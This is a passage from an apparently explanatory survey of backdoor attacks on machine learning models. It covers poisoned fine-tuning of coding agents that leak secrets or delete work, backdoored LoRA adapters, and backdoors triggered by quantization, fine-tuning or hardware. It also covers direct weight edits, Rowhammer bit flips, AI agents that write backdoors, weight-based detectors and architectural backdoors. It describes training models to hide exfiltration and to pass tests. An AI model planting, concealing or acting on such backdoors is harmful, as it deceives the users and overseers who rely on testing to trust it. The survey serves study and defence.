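These rates count only conversations in which the model produced the word, which happened in 22% to 60% of attempts. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives an overall success rate between 22% (Gemma) and 56% (Llama 2). Even the lower rate offers little protection, because an attacker who is also the user can try again.

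The Gemma results also show that a model may learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. When the innocent question failed to produce the word, the model still complied with about 17% of the harmful requests that followed, compared with 1% after unrelated conversations. It had apparently tied some of the behaviour to the topics rather than the word, which makes the backdoor a little easier to find by accident. A tester would still have to try conversations with several turns, since single questions can't activate it.

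An attack's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reran published attacks under common conditions and found that their success depended heavily on the model, but not in any simple way on its size. Earlier work had reported that backdoors planted in one language carried over to other languages almost perfectly in larger models. In the rerun, which used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, the backdoors did not carry over at all.

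### Backdoored adapters

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + AᵀB

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. A and B are much smaller tables. A has r rows and m columns, and B has r rows and n columns. Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, so the product AᵀB has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers save A and B in a file called an adapter, which other people can attach to their own copy of the base model.

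*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts over 3,000 adapters for the Llama models alone. Individual developers make most adapters, and nobody certifies them. A user who trusts the base model's publisher may therefore still install a backdoor by adding an adapter from an unknown developer.

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in six public adapters, including one that answers medical questions and one that masks personal data. Like Liu and colleagues seven years earlier, they generated a substitute for the original training data, but this time a language model wrote inputs suited to each task and the adapter itself supplied the answers. They used this data to train a heavily poisoned copy, then blended that copy with the original adapter, keeping the parts of the original that mattered most to its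 normal performance.

On four of the adapters, the blend produced 50% to 70% fewer false activations than earlier methods, with a comparable attack success rate. Chen and colleagues could also trade stealth against attack success by changing the proportions of the blend, without further training.

An adapter is convenient to inspect because the whole change to the base model sits in one small file. The inspector still has to separate the backdoor from the legitimate skill, which is stored in the same weights. Comparing the file with the original adapter would help, but a user who downloads what looks like an improved version expects it to differ.

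### Agents that misuse their tools

A backdoor in an agent can do damage directly, because the program around the model, called a harness, carries out the model's commands. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints can both make coding agents run an attacker's code.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned with a backdoor that makes it leak stored information about its user. When a question contains certain subject terms, the agent looks up this information, sends it out in a request that resembles a search, and then answers the question helpfully. The fine-tuning set had 2,500 examples for each trigger pattern.

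In *Sleeper Cell* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues used the year as the trigger, as Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments had in 2024. They started from a public model with 4 billion parameters and generated 1,000 conversations about routine programming tasks. In the clean version of each conversation, the date fell between 2015 and 2025 and the agent ran one useful command. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the agent also sent the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords, to the attacker.

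Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a program rewards the better attempts. They rewarded the model for sending the data only in 2026 and never mentioning it. The finished model did so in 99.6% of triggered tests and activated falsely in 0.7% of clean ones.

The concealment stage seems to have mattered less than the paper suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the attack success rate to 98.1%, and the model mentioned the theft in only 0.23% of its answers before the concealment stage, compared with 0.16% afterwards.

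The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that such a drop could be a sign of tampering, and that training a model to deceive may make it less truthful in general. But the score had already fallen to 0.59 before the concealment stage, and the model's score on a test of common sense also fell, from 0.79 to 0.66. Narrow fine-tuning can damage a model even without a backdoor. The experiment did not include a model trained only on the clean conversations, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to the backdoor.

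They also recommend testing agents at settings that make their output more random, because that output might reveal the model's intentions. They measured this in conversations that contained the trigger, so their results don't show that it works for a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Trying future dates would be a simpler test for this backdoor.

Syros and colleagues tested whether a backdoor works outside the kind of task used to plant it. They fine-tuned two models on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned ones, in which the trigger was a keyword in something the agent read, such as a file. The backdoored agents deleted the user's work, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote access. The researchers then hid the keyword in five well-known software projects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

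| Poisoned examples | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 240 | Some | 0% |
| About 600 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| About 1,200 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The reported amounts of 10%, 25% and 50% are percentages of the clean tasks, not of the whole dataset. The data also included a matching clean example for each poisoned one, so at the highest setting a quarter of all examples were poisoned.

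The experiment kept the number of clean tasks fixed, so it can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples mattered. The numbers are in the same range as SilentCall's minimum of 750 examples. Teaching an agent a new action seems to take several hundred examples or more, while switching off refusals takes about 50. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and triggers.

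Syros and colleagues found that the attack depended on the model's written reasoning. Their poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who reads the agent's reasoning could therefore catch this backdoor when it fires. But Syros and colleagues cite other work in which backdoored models produced innocent-looking reasoning, so such reasoning does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

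Planting the backdoor also made the agents worse at programming, and Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to repair this. The smaller model's score on one terminal benchmark fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, then rose to 35.6% after the repair. This is above the original model's score, but the original had not received the same extra training, so the comparison favors the backdoored model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was 47.3% after the repair. The paper claims that repair recovers most or all of the loss, but this holds for the larger model only when tasks that timed out are excluded. The backdoors survived the repair almost unchanged.

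The harness strongly affected whether the backdoors worked. Syros and colleagues planted them using conversations from the coding program Claude Code. In another program, Pi, the success rate was 74% for the smaller model and 77% for the larger, and in Codex it was 37% and 63%. They also built a version that required both the keyword and a tool found only in Claude Code. With the tool present, it succeeded in 63% of tests on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. To trigger such a backdoor, a tester would need the keyword and would have to run the agent in the program its users will have, with the same tools switched on.

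### Backdoors that appear after testing

Some triggers are changes that users make to the model. The most common of these changes is quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights so that it fits on a smaller computer. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns both 2.6 and 3.4 into 3. Two models with different weights can therefore behave differently but become identical once compressed.

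Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They fine-tuned a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the bad behaviour away, keeping every weight within its range. The full-size model behaves well, but rounding its weights brings back the bad behaviour. In their experiments, the rounded models wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into answers or refused harmless requests.

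This method requires knowing exactly how the rounding works. GGUF, a popular file format for running models on home computers, fits its rounding to the weights, which makes the safe ranges harder to calculate. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) estimated the ranges from the rounding errors instead. The rate of insecure code differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between the full-size and compressed models.

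Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues wanted a backdoor to survive the victim's training, but in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) wanted that training to bring it out. While preparing the model, they simulated some of the victim's fine-tuning and measured how the model would behave afterwards. With a single simulated step, the objective looks roughly like this:

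L_clean(θ) + λ × L_target(θ − η∇L_victim(θ))

The first part rewards good behaviour before fine-tuning, and the second rewards the target behaviour after it. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which data the victim will use. In the experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on various data sets made models advertise products, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

A model's answer can depend on the hardware it runs on, because processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and so make slightly different rounding errors. These errors are normally too small to change an answer. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes models altered so that a chosen input sits almost exactly on the border between two answers. The difference in rounding then leads one type of graphics processor to produce one answer and another type to produce the other.

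Each of these attacks can defeat a test of the downloaded file. Someone who plans to compress a model needs to test the compressed version in each format they use. A company that fine-tunes a model needs to test it again afterwards, even if its own data is clean. These tests can work without a secret word, because the compressed or fine-tuned model misbehaves on ordinary requests. An attacker could presumably also require a trigger in the input, and then ordinary tests of the altered model would miss the backdoor too. Hardware backdoors are harder to test for, since the tester needs both the right processor and the input the attacker chose.

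### Filtering the fine-tuning data

A company that fine-tunes on data from outsiders can look for poisoned examples before training. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient that each example would produce in the model's last layer. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and a standard decomposition splits it into separate directions of change, each with a size. Dividing the 16 largest sizes by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆. GradSentry then measures how evenly the change is spread, with k = 16:

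H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

H is 0 when the whole change lies in one direction and 1 when every direction has an equal share. With four directions, for example, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an H of about 0.12.

Poisoned examples tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues explain that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it to link the trigger to the response, which spreads the change over more directions. GradSentry discards examples that score above a threshold, which it normally places in the gap between low and high scores.

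Tests of the GradSentry filter on Llama 2 used four sets of questions and four kinds of trigger, with one in ten examples poisoned. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It also discarded clean examples. Its published scores imply that these made up 42% to 46% of what it removed from the WebQA questions, though the trained model's accuracy barely fell.

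A competing filter, GraCeFul, missed about a tenth of the poisoned WebQA examples, but the attacks still failed completely. This fits the other evidence that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and suggests that a filter doesn't have to catch all of them to stop an attack.

All four attacks in these tests made the model add the same malicious link to its answer, which is unusual in an answer to a factual question. Zhao and colleagues' main tests therefore provide little evidence about examples whose answer is just "Sure", or in which an agent runs a plausible command.

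These filters also need access to the fine-tuning data. They could help a company whose contractor supplies poisoned examples, as in Tan and colleagues' scenario. They can't help someone who downloads a model like those of Syros or Pallakonda, because the attacker did the fine-tuning and the user receives only the resulting model. They also can't stop a backdoor that the user's own fine-tuning activates, because that data is clean.

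Publishing the fine-tuning data with a checkpoint doesn't prove that the model is clean, because an attacker could release a clean data set with a backdoored model. A user could check by repeating the fine-tuning from the same base model. This takes much less compute than repeating a pretraining run, but comparing the resulting model with the published one is just as hard without the trigger.

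## Experiments that edit the weights directly

In the three-weight spam filter, a direct edit meant replacing a single 0 with −20. A large network has no single weight for the trigger word, so the attacker has to repurpose existing neurons, some to detect the trigger and others to turn that detection into the target behaviour. Attackers choose neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate, because changing those has little effect on clean accuracy.

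### What one neuron adds to the output

As a language model reads a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each position that represents what it has read so far. Each layer adds something to this list, and the final version determines the next token. Many of these additions come from feed-forward neurons. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, write the calculation for one such neuron in a modern language model roughly like this:

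activation: a(h) = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

contribution: a(h) × d

Here h is the list for the current position, and g, u and d are the neuron's three sets of weights. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results, so g · h is a score for how well h matches the pattern in g. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The activation is a single number for how strongly the neuron responds, and the neuron adds that number times d to the list.

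If g and u are the same, a score of 10 gives an activation of about 100, and a score of −10 gives about 0.005. If triggered inputs score 10 and all others score −10, the neuron works as a switch, and the weights in d determine what it switches on. If d points in the direction that the output layer associates with a certain token, a strong activation makes the model write that token.

### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

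Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built backdoors into image classifiers that had already been trained. They first turned off parts of each network one at a time to see which ones affected accuracy. In one type of network, altering any one of about 90% of the filters, the small pattern detectors in the early layers, lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Among the neurons that had little effect on accuracy, they picked those that already responded slightly differently to the trigger. They amplified this difference from layer to layer and connected the last of these neurons to the target answer.

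The experiments covered four data sets (handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces) and four architectures. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every backdoored network, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. The edits took between a few minutes and an hour and used 50 to 250 images. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while ordinary data poisoning needed at least 1,000 images for a similar result.

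Hong and colleagues also adjusted the edited neurons to stay inactive on clean images, so that later training on such images would not change their weights. Further training on clean images lowered the attack success rate by up to 11 percentage points in the edited networks, compared with 16 in poisoned ones. They also tested pruning, which deletes the least active filters. The edited backdoors survived it better than poisoned ones on images of house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10.

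Hong and colleagues doubt that any defence can stop every attack of this kind. They show that single neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so an attacker can in principle combine them to compute any rule, much as a programmer can hide any behaviour in compiled software. This is an argument by analogy, not a proof. It does not rule out detectors that catch particular edits, and Hong and colleagues accept that some detector exists for any given backdoored network. They would rather have the trainer supply cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure.

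### A backdoor as an edited fact

Researchers have developed model editing to correct single facts in a language model without retraining it. The method treats a table of feed-forward weights, W, as a kind of reference book. A subject such as "the Eiffel Tower" produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the product Wk is what the model retrieves about it. To make the model retrieve v instead, an editor can compute, in simplified form:

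W′ = W + (v − Wk)cᵀ, where c · k = 1

The new table returns exactly v for the key k. If c is nearly at right angles to the keys of other subjects, the model's other knowledge hardly changes.

*BadEdit* (2024) treats a backdoor as a fact of this kind, where the key represents the trigger and the value leads to the output the attacker wants. The attacker needs write access to the weights and works out the key and value from a small set of triggered examples. The PoisonGPT demonstration used the same family of methods to plant a falsehood in a public model.

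Zeng and colleagues point out that such edits give less control over the exact wording as the target text gets longer. This matters little for a wrong label or a one-word answer, but a command with one wrong character may not run.

### Flipped bits in a running model

A bit-flip attack changes the weights after a server has loaded them into memory. The usual method, Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness of memory chips. A program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory can disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if those rows belong to another program. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine and know the model well enough to choose which bits to flip, but doesn't need write access to the checkpoint.

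Flipping a single bit can have a large effect. If the spam filter stores each weight as an 8-bit signed integer, the top bit counts for −128. Flipping it changes the rare word's weight from 0 to −128, and the filter then lets through mail that contains the word and as many as 64 suspicious links.

Early studies simulated the flips in software. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, reported the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware. An attacker can flip only some of the bits in a real chip, so the researchers limited themselves to one flip per page (a fixed-size block of memory) and adjusted the trigger to suit the flips.

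According to *ROBBIN* (2026), even this is too optimistic. Rowhammer also flips bits the attacker did not choose, and these extra changes can overwhelm the backdoor's effect. Because weak cells are in different places on each chip, a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another. Although one flipped bit can be enough to backdoor a model, an attacker still needs a chip with a weak cell in the right place. The backdoor also disappears when the server reloads the original file.

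### Seven neurons in a coding agent

Lazarus, which Zeng and colleagues developed at Microsoft, makes an agent write a complete command. The command can be short if, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, it downloads and runs a larger program. Lazarus assigns one neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer to each token of the command. The first neuron responds to the trigger and makes the model write the first token. The second responds to the trigger followed by that token, and so on to the end of the command.

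The method reuses dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. To find them, Zeng and colleagues set neurons' activations to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In two of their three models, they could zero out 128 neurons at once and keep the average divergence below 0.001. The method needs fewer than ten neurons for a short command.

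The new weights are calculated from recorded examples. In most of the tests, they are then refined with 500 steps of gradient descent on the selected neurons alone, so the refined version falls between a pure edit and very narrow fine-tuning.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the edit must work. Suppose the command has P tokens, and h₁ to h_P are the model's internal lists at the points where it should write them. Editing P neurons is enough if none of these lists is a weighted sum of the others and the output layer is able to rank each token first. The theorem also limits the change to clean behaviour, but only if the triggered lists are separable from the clean ones. For each position p in the command, there must be a direction r_p and a positive number ρ such that:

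r_p · h_p ≥ ρ

r_p · h ≤ −ρ for every clean list h and every other position in the command

A flat boundary can separate the triggered case from everything else. Setting the neuron's g and u to a large multiple of r_p then produces the switch described earlier.

If silencing the chosen neurons causes an average divergence of at most κ, the edit shifts an average of at most √(κ/2) + ε of the next-token probability to different tokens, where the attacker can make ε as small as they like. For κ = 0.001, the first term is about 2.2%.

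This guarantee covers only the clean inputs that the attacker included in the calculation, and it has no bearing on whether someone who reads the weights can find the edit. As evidence for separability, Zeng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal lists of numbers to distinguish triggered from clean contexts, with over 96% accuracy. That result is not enough for the theorem, which requires a separate boundary for each position in the command. Some of the accuracy may also have come from the surrounding text, since similar classifiers did better than chance even before the trigger appeared.

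In the experiments, the trigger was an ordinary string that already occurred in about half of the agents' sessions, and the command only printed a harmless marker. Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used 23 recorded sessions, seven of which contained the trigger.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions | Attack success rate | Divergence on clean text |
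|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The paper's summary calls Qwen3.6-27B "equally vulnerable", which these figures don't support. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because Qwen's test sessions came from several agent programs, including one absent from the examples, while Nemotron's all came from the same program.

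The success rates in the table come from recorded sessions in which the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens of the command at each step. This makes success easier, because an early mistake can't lead to later ones. When Nemotron wrote freely, the version with 2,405 examples still succeeded about 99% of the time, but it also issued the command in 0.14% of clean sessions (about three out of 2,169). There were no such leaks in the recorded sessions.

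The edited Qwen models performed nearly as well as the original on ordinary work. The original solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions solved 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

The results depended on the agent program, as in the Kerkoporta experiments by Syros and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues built a version with 60 edited neurons to write the same command in the formats of many agent programs. It produced the complete text in 75% of triggered sessions in one familiar program, 26% in another, and 40% in an unfamiliar one. Most failures in the second program had the right command but a mistake in the surrounding punctuation.

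### AI agents that do the editing

Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues spent the following months turning it into a general method. By November, other researchers had shown that an agent could do the whole job.

*TrojanMaxxing* gave this task to agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agents targeted five vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in words. Three of the models moderate content, and the backdoor made them rate harmful images as safe. The other two answer questions about text in images, and the backdoor made them give a fixed answer regardless of the document's contents. The trigger was a pattern that changed each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels, too little for a person to notice.

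The agents worked without internet access. They could run the target model a limited number of times on a small set of images and submit candidates to a scoring program, but they could not use gradients or training. They designed both the edit and the trigger.

On content moderation, the attack success rate was 93% to 100%, and scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On reading text, the success rate was 78% to 100%. The 78% came from one model's results on scanned receipts, where the trigger often failed on tall, narrow images. When it failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer instead of the right one. Each edit changed less than 0.03% of the weights and cost less than $30 in agent fees. The edits for which the paper gives a time took between one and two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

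The agents arrived at much the same design as Lazarus for making a model write a fixed text, in which barely used neurons each force one token. On one moderation model, the Mythos agent instead altered the part that processes images so that a triggered picture looked like a blank grey one to the rest of the model. The rest of the model then correctly classified the blank picture as safe.

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* set a stricter test. The editing model received the weights and a description of the backdoor, but it had no task examples and could not run the target model. All five editing models succeeded on a small digit classifier. Four succeeded on a larger image network, and only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on a language model with half a billion parameters.

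Astra changed six weights in the digit classifier with no measurable effect on clean accuracy. In the language model it changed 119,300, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. Even a small edit can noticeably reduce clean accuracy. On the image network, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights of the four successful editors, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 69%. The paper has no complete record of repeated attempts, so these results show what the editors can do but not how often a request succeeds.

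An attacker still needs write access, but no longer needs a deep understanding of neural networks. But *TrojanMaxxing* supplied a purpose-built workspace, tools and a general working method, so its results don't show that a one-sentence request to a chatbot would be enough.

### Traces in the weights

These edits are concentrated in a few neurons, which makes them easy to make but also easy to spot. Those neurons have to outweigh the rest of the model when the trigger appears, which usually requires very large weights.

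Zeng and colleagues built a detector for Lazarus that needs only the suspect checkpoint, with no clean original for comparison. It combines five measurements of the last feed-forward layer. Three follow from the way the edit works:

- whether a neuron's g and u point in the same direction, as they do in the switch
- whether its d points towards one particular token
- whether its d is unusually large

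The other two came from asking an AI model how it would look for such edits. They check whether all three sets of weights in one neuron are unusually large or small together.

The researchers fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and both sets included variants of all three. The test therefore doesn't show how well the detector works on a new base model or another kind of edit.

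The false positives would also be a problem for a public hub. Suppose one in every thousand models there has such an edit. Among 100,000 models, the detector would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag nearly 9,700, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to inspect all 217 checkpoints, one at a time, and let them run each one. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and never called an edited one clean, but it reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints, but it identified 56% of the edited ones and wrongly cleared another 41%. A flag from Astra was therefore useful evidence that a checkpoint had been edited, but the absence of a flag from either model was weak evidence that it was clean.

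In *TrojanMaxxing*, an agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. The paper gives no sample size for this test, but its results cover seven edited models made from five originals. If those five were the only clean models, the lack of false positives is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

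The agent reported three traces. A few layers contained weights of unusual size while the layers around them looked smooth. Some weights carried a signal through channels that the model otherwise hardly used. Others pointed directly towards a target word such as "Safe" and away from its opposite.

Edits are easier to detect when the original model is available for comparison. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used gradients to choose which weights to change. In one model, Phi-2, he altered about 0.0002% of the weights in five and a half minutes and made it produce a short marker. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's throughout eight ordinary prompts, so its behaviour showed almost no sign of the edit. But when the weights were compared, the most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations from the average.

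Such a difference proves that someone changed the model, but not that it has a backdoor. Tanveer found large outliers in two models where his edit had failed to produce the marker, and harmless fine-tuning also caused anomalies. His scanner for cases where the original model is unavailable labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, as suspicious. It could therefore help an investigator decide where to look first, but not clear a model for use.

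Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires the original weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its claimed base model. The comparison can reveal an edit like Lazarus because it changes a few neurons a lot, whereas benign fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights. This works for a copy of a public model, but not if the developer's own staff edited the weights before the first release and nobody kept a clean copy.

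The attackers in the Lazarus and *TrojanMaxxing* experiments aimed for a high success rate and normal behaviour on clean inputs, and did not try to hide their edits from someone reading the weights. Hong and colleagues did limit the size of their edited weights, and found that the edited networks were hard to identify with a statistical check of the weights. Their networks were small image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models. It is still a reason to treat the high detection rates of 2026 as applying only to attackers who do not try to hide their edits.

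### Rounding an edited model

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which could erase a small edit. To test this, *TrojanMaxxing* compressed its edited models to 4 and 8 bits per weight and ran each on 50 examples.

One backdoor, which the Opus agent edited into ShieldGemma 2, survived completely at both 4 and 8 bits. The trigger still worked every time, and the edited model matched the unedited one on at least 98% of clean inputs. A backdoor in PaliGemma, one of the text-reading models, worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but never at 8 bits. In Qwen2-VL, the other text-reading model, the trigger no longer produced the attacker's exact answer at either setting, but it still spoiled every answer at 4 bits.

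Rounding that removed the backdoor often ruined the model as well. At 8 bits, the edited QwenGuard models produced malformed output on nearly all clean inputs, although the unedited model worked normally at the same setting. This is probably because rounding methods often set their step size by the largest weight in a group. If the largest weight is 0.5, 8-bit rounding uses steps of about 0.004. If an edit adds a weight of 50, the steps grow to about 0.4, and an ordinary weight of 0.1 becomes 0.

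The paper reports that quantizing the Opus agent's edited QwenGuard model to 4 bits removed the backdoor, and that the quantized model still agreed with the unedited model on 98% of clean inputs. This result is an exception to the paper's conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness.

Tanveer's simpler simulation of rounding damaged the backdoors more. At 4 bits, the target output disappeared from every model he measured, and at 8 bits it disappeared from Phi-2 and Phi-4-mini. He did not use the formats in which people distribute compressed models, and he did not design his attacks to withstand rounding. A user who compresses a suspect model might remove the backdoor by luck, but can't tell from ordinary use whether that has happened. If a model breaks when compressed but its supposed original does not, that is a useful warning sign.

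## Experiments that change the model's structure or its compiler

Suppose the structural backdoor in the spam filter is a line of code that subtracts 20 points from the score of any mail containing the rare word. If a user threw away all three weights and retrained the filter on untampered mail, the weights would come out as before, and spam with the word would still pass, because training doesn't change the program.

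### A detector without weights

A neural network's architecture is equivalent to that program. Software usually stores it as a computational graph, which lists the network's operations and shows where each one sends its result. Some operations use learned weights, while others, such as adding two lists of numbers or picking the largest number in a list, work the same way before and after training. An attacker who can edit the graph can build a trigger detector entirely from these fixed operations.

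*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tests backdoors built into the structure of image classifiers. The attacker controls only the file that defines the model's graph and uses only common components. The victim copies the definition from a public code repository and trains the network on their own data.

The researchers altered a layer in the middle of the network that shrinks the output of the earlier layers. They added a second connection to this layer, which runs directly from the input image through a detector. The detector's output is close to zero for ordinary images and very large for images that contain a small black-and-white checkerboard. The layer adds this output to its normal result, so the checkerboard badly distorts the signal to the later layers and they give a wrong answer.

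The detector has to take the original image as its input, because the attacker doesn't know what weights the victim's training will produce and so can't predict what the checkerboard will look like after several layers. The detector also can't contain learned weights, or retraining could destroy it.

The detector must also rarely fire on clean images, because training can cancel out a detector that fires often. In the spam filter, this would happen if the honest training data included spam with the rare word. The learned weight for that word would rise towards +20 and offset the 20 points that the program subtracts. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' first detector responded to a white square, which can occur by chance. They replaced it with one that needs black and white pixels in the same small area.

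### Retraining from scratch

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with one planted by data poisoning, as in BadNets, and one planted by editing weights, as Hong and colleagues did. They made 50 models with each attack and kept the best, as an attacker could. The accuracy figures below are for CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%.

| Backdoor | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | After fine-tuning on a new task | After retraining from scratch |
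|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Data poisoning | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded gradually | Gone |
| Weight edit | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Still worked | Still worked |

For the fine-tuning test, the researchers adapted backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs to Belgian ones. For the retraining test, they reset all the weights to random values and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities. The checkerboard then reduced the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor to chance. In one example, this network labelled every triggered photograph as Will Smith. The other two networks were no more sensitive to the trigger than one without a backdoor.

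The weight-based backdoors were bound to disappear in the retraining test, because the victim deleted the weights that held them and retrained on clean data. The fine-tuning test is a fairer comparison. Edited backdoors survived it much less well than they survived further training in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where they did slightly better than poisoned ones. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used their own version of the edit and switched to a new task, and either could explain the difference.

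The architectural backdoor reduced the retrained face classifier's clean accuracy. The attacker also couldn't choose which wrong answer it produced, because the victim's new weights determined how the model responded to the distorted signal. In the conference version of the paper, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) added a variant that connects the detector to a single output. This variant produced the chosen answer every time, even after retraining, but its unusual final layer is easier to notice.

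### Any trigger, whatever the weights

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. They used basic arithmetic to build a NAND gate, a piece of logic that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Any yes-or-no rule can be built out of NAND gates, so an attacker can make a detector for any exact pattern. If d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, a simple backdoor multiplies the network's output f(x) by a switch:

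f′(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

The switch is normally 1, which leaves the output unchanged, but the trigger sets it to 0, which makes every output 0 whatever the weights in f. The zero also blocks the gradient, so the victim can't remove the backdoor even by training the network on triggered images with correct labels. Other versions force a chosen output instead of zeros.

Langford and colleagues built 12 types of architectural backdoor, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network, and whether the attacker chooses the output. All 12 had a 100% attack success rate and no effect on clean accuracy. The typical backdoor added nine lines of code and made the model about 5% slower, although one type made it more than 100 times slower. Every experiment used the checkerboard trigger, so the claim that any trigger will work relies on reasoning about how the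 backdoors are built.

They also trained networks with and without the backdoors from the same random starting point. The final weights were identical to the last bit, so inspecting the weights alone cannot reveal the backdoors.

A perfect detector for an exact pattern is also fragile. Langford and colleagues put a small trainable layer in front of the network and another behind it. The first layer changes the image slightly before it reaches the detector, so the attacker's pattern no longer matches. The backdoor remains, but the attacker no longer knows how to activate it. The added layers reduced accuracy only slightly.

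Structural changes also allow attacks that are normally impossible through changes to the weights alone. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and an ordinary architecture keeps the requests separate. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors, including some for language models, that break this separation. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that one user's request could then leak, overwrite or subtly bias another user's answer.

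### Steering a vision-language model

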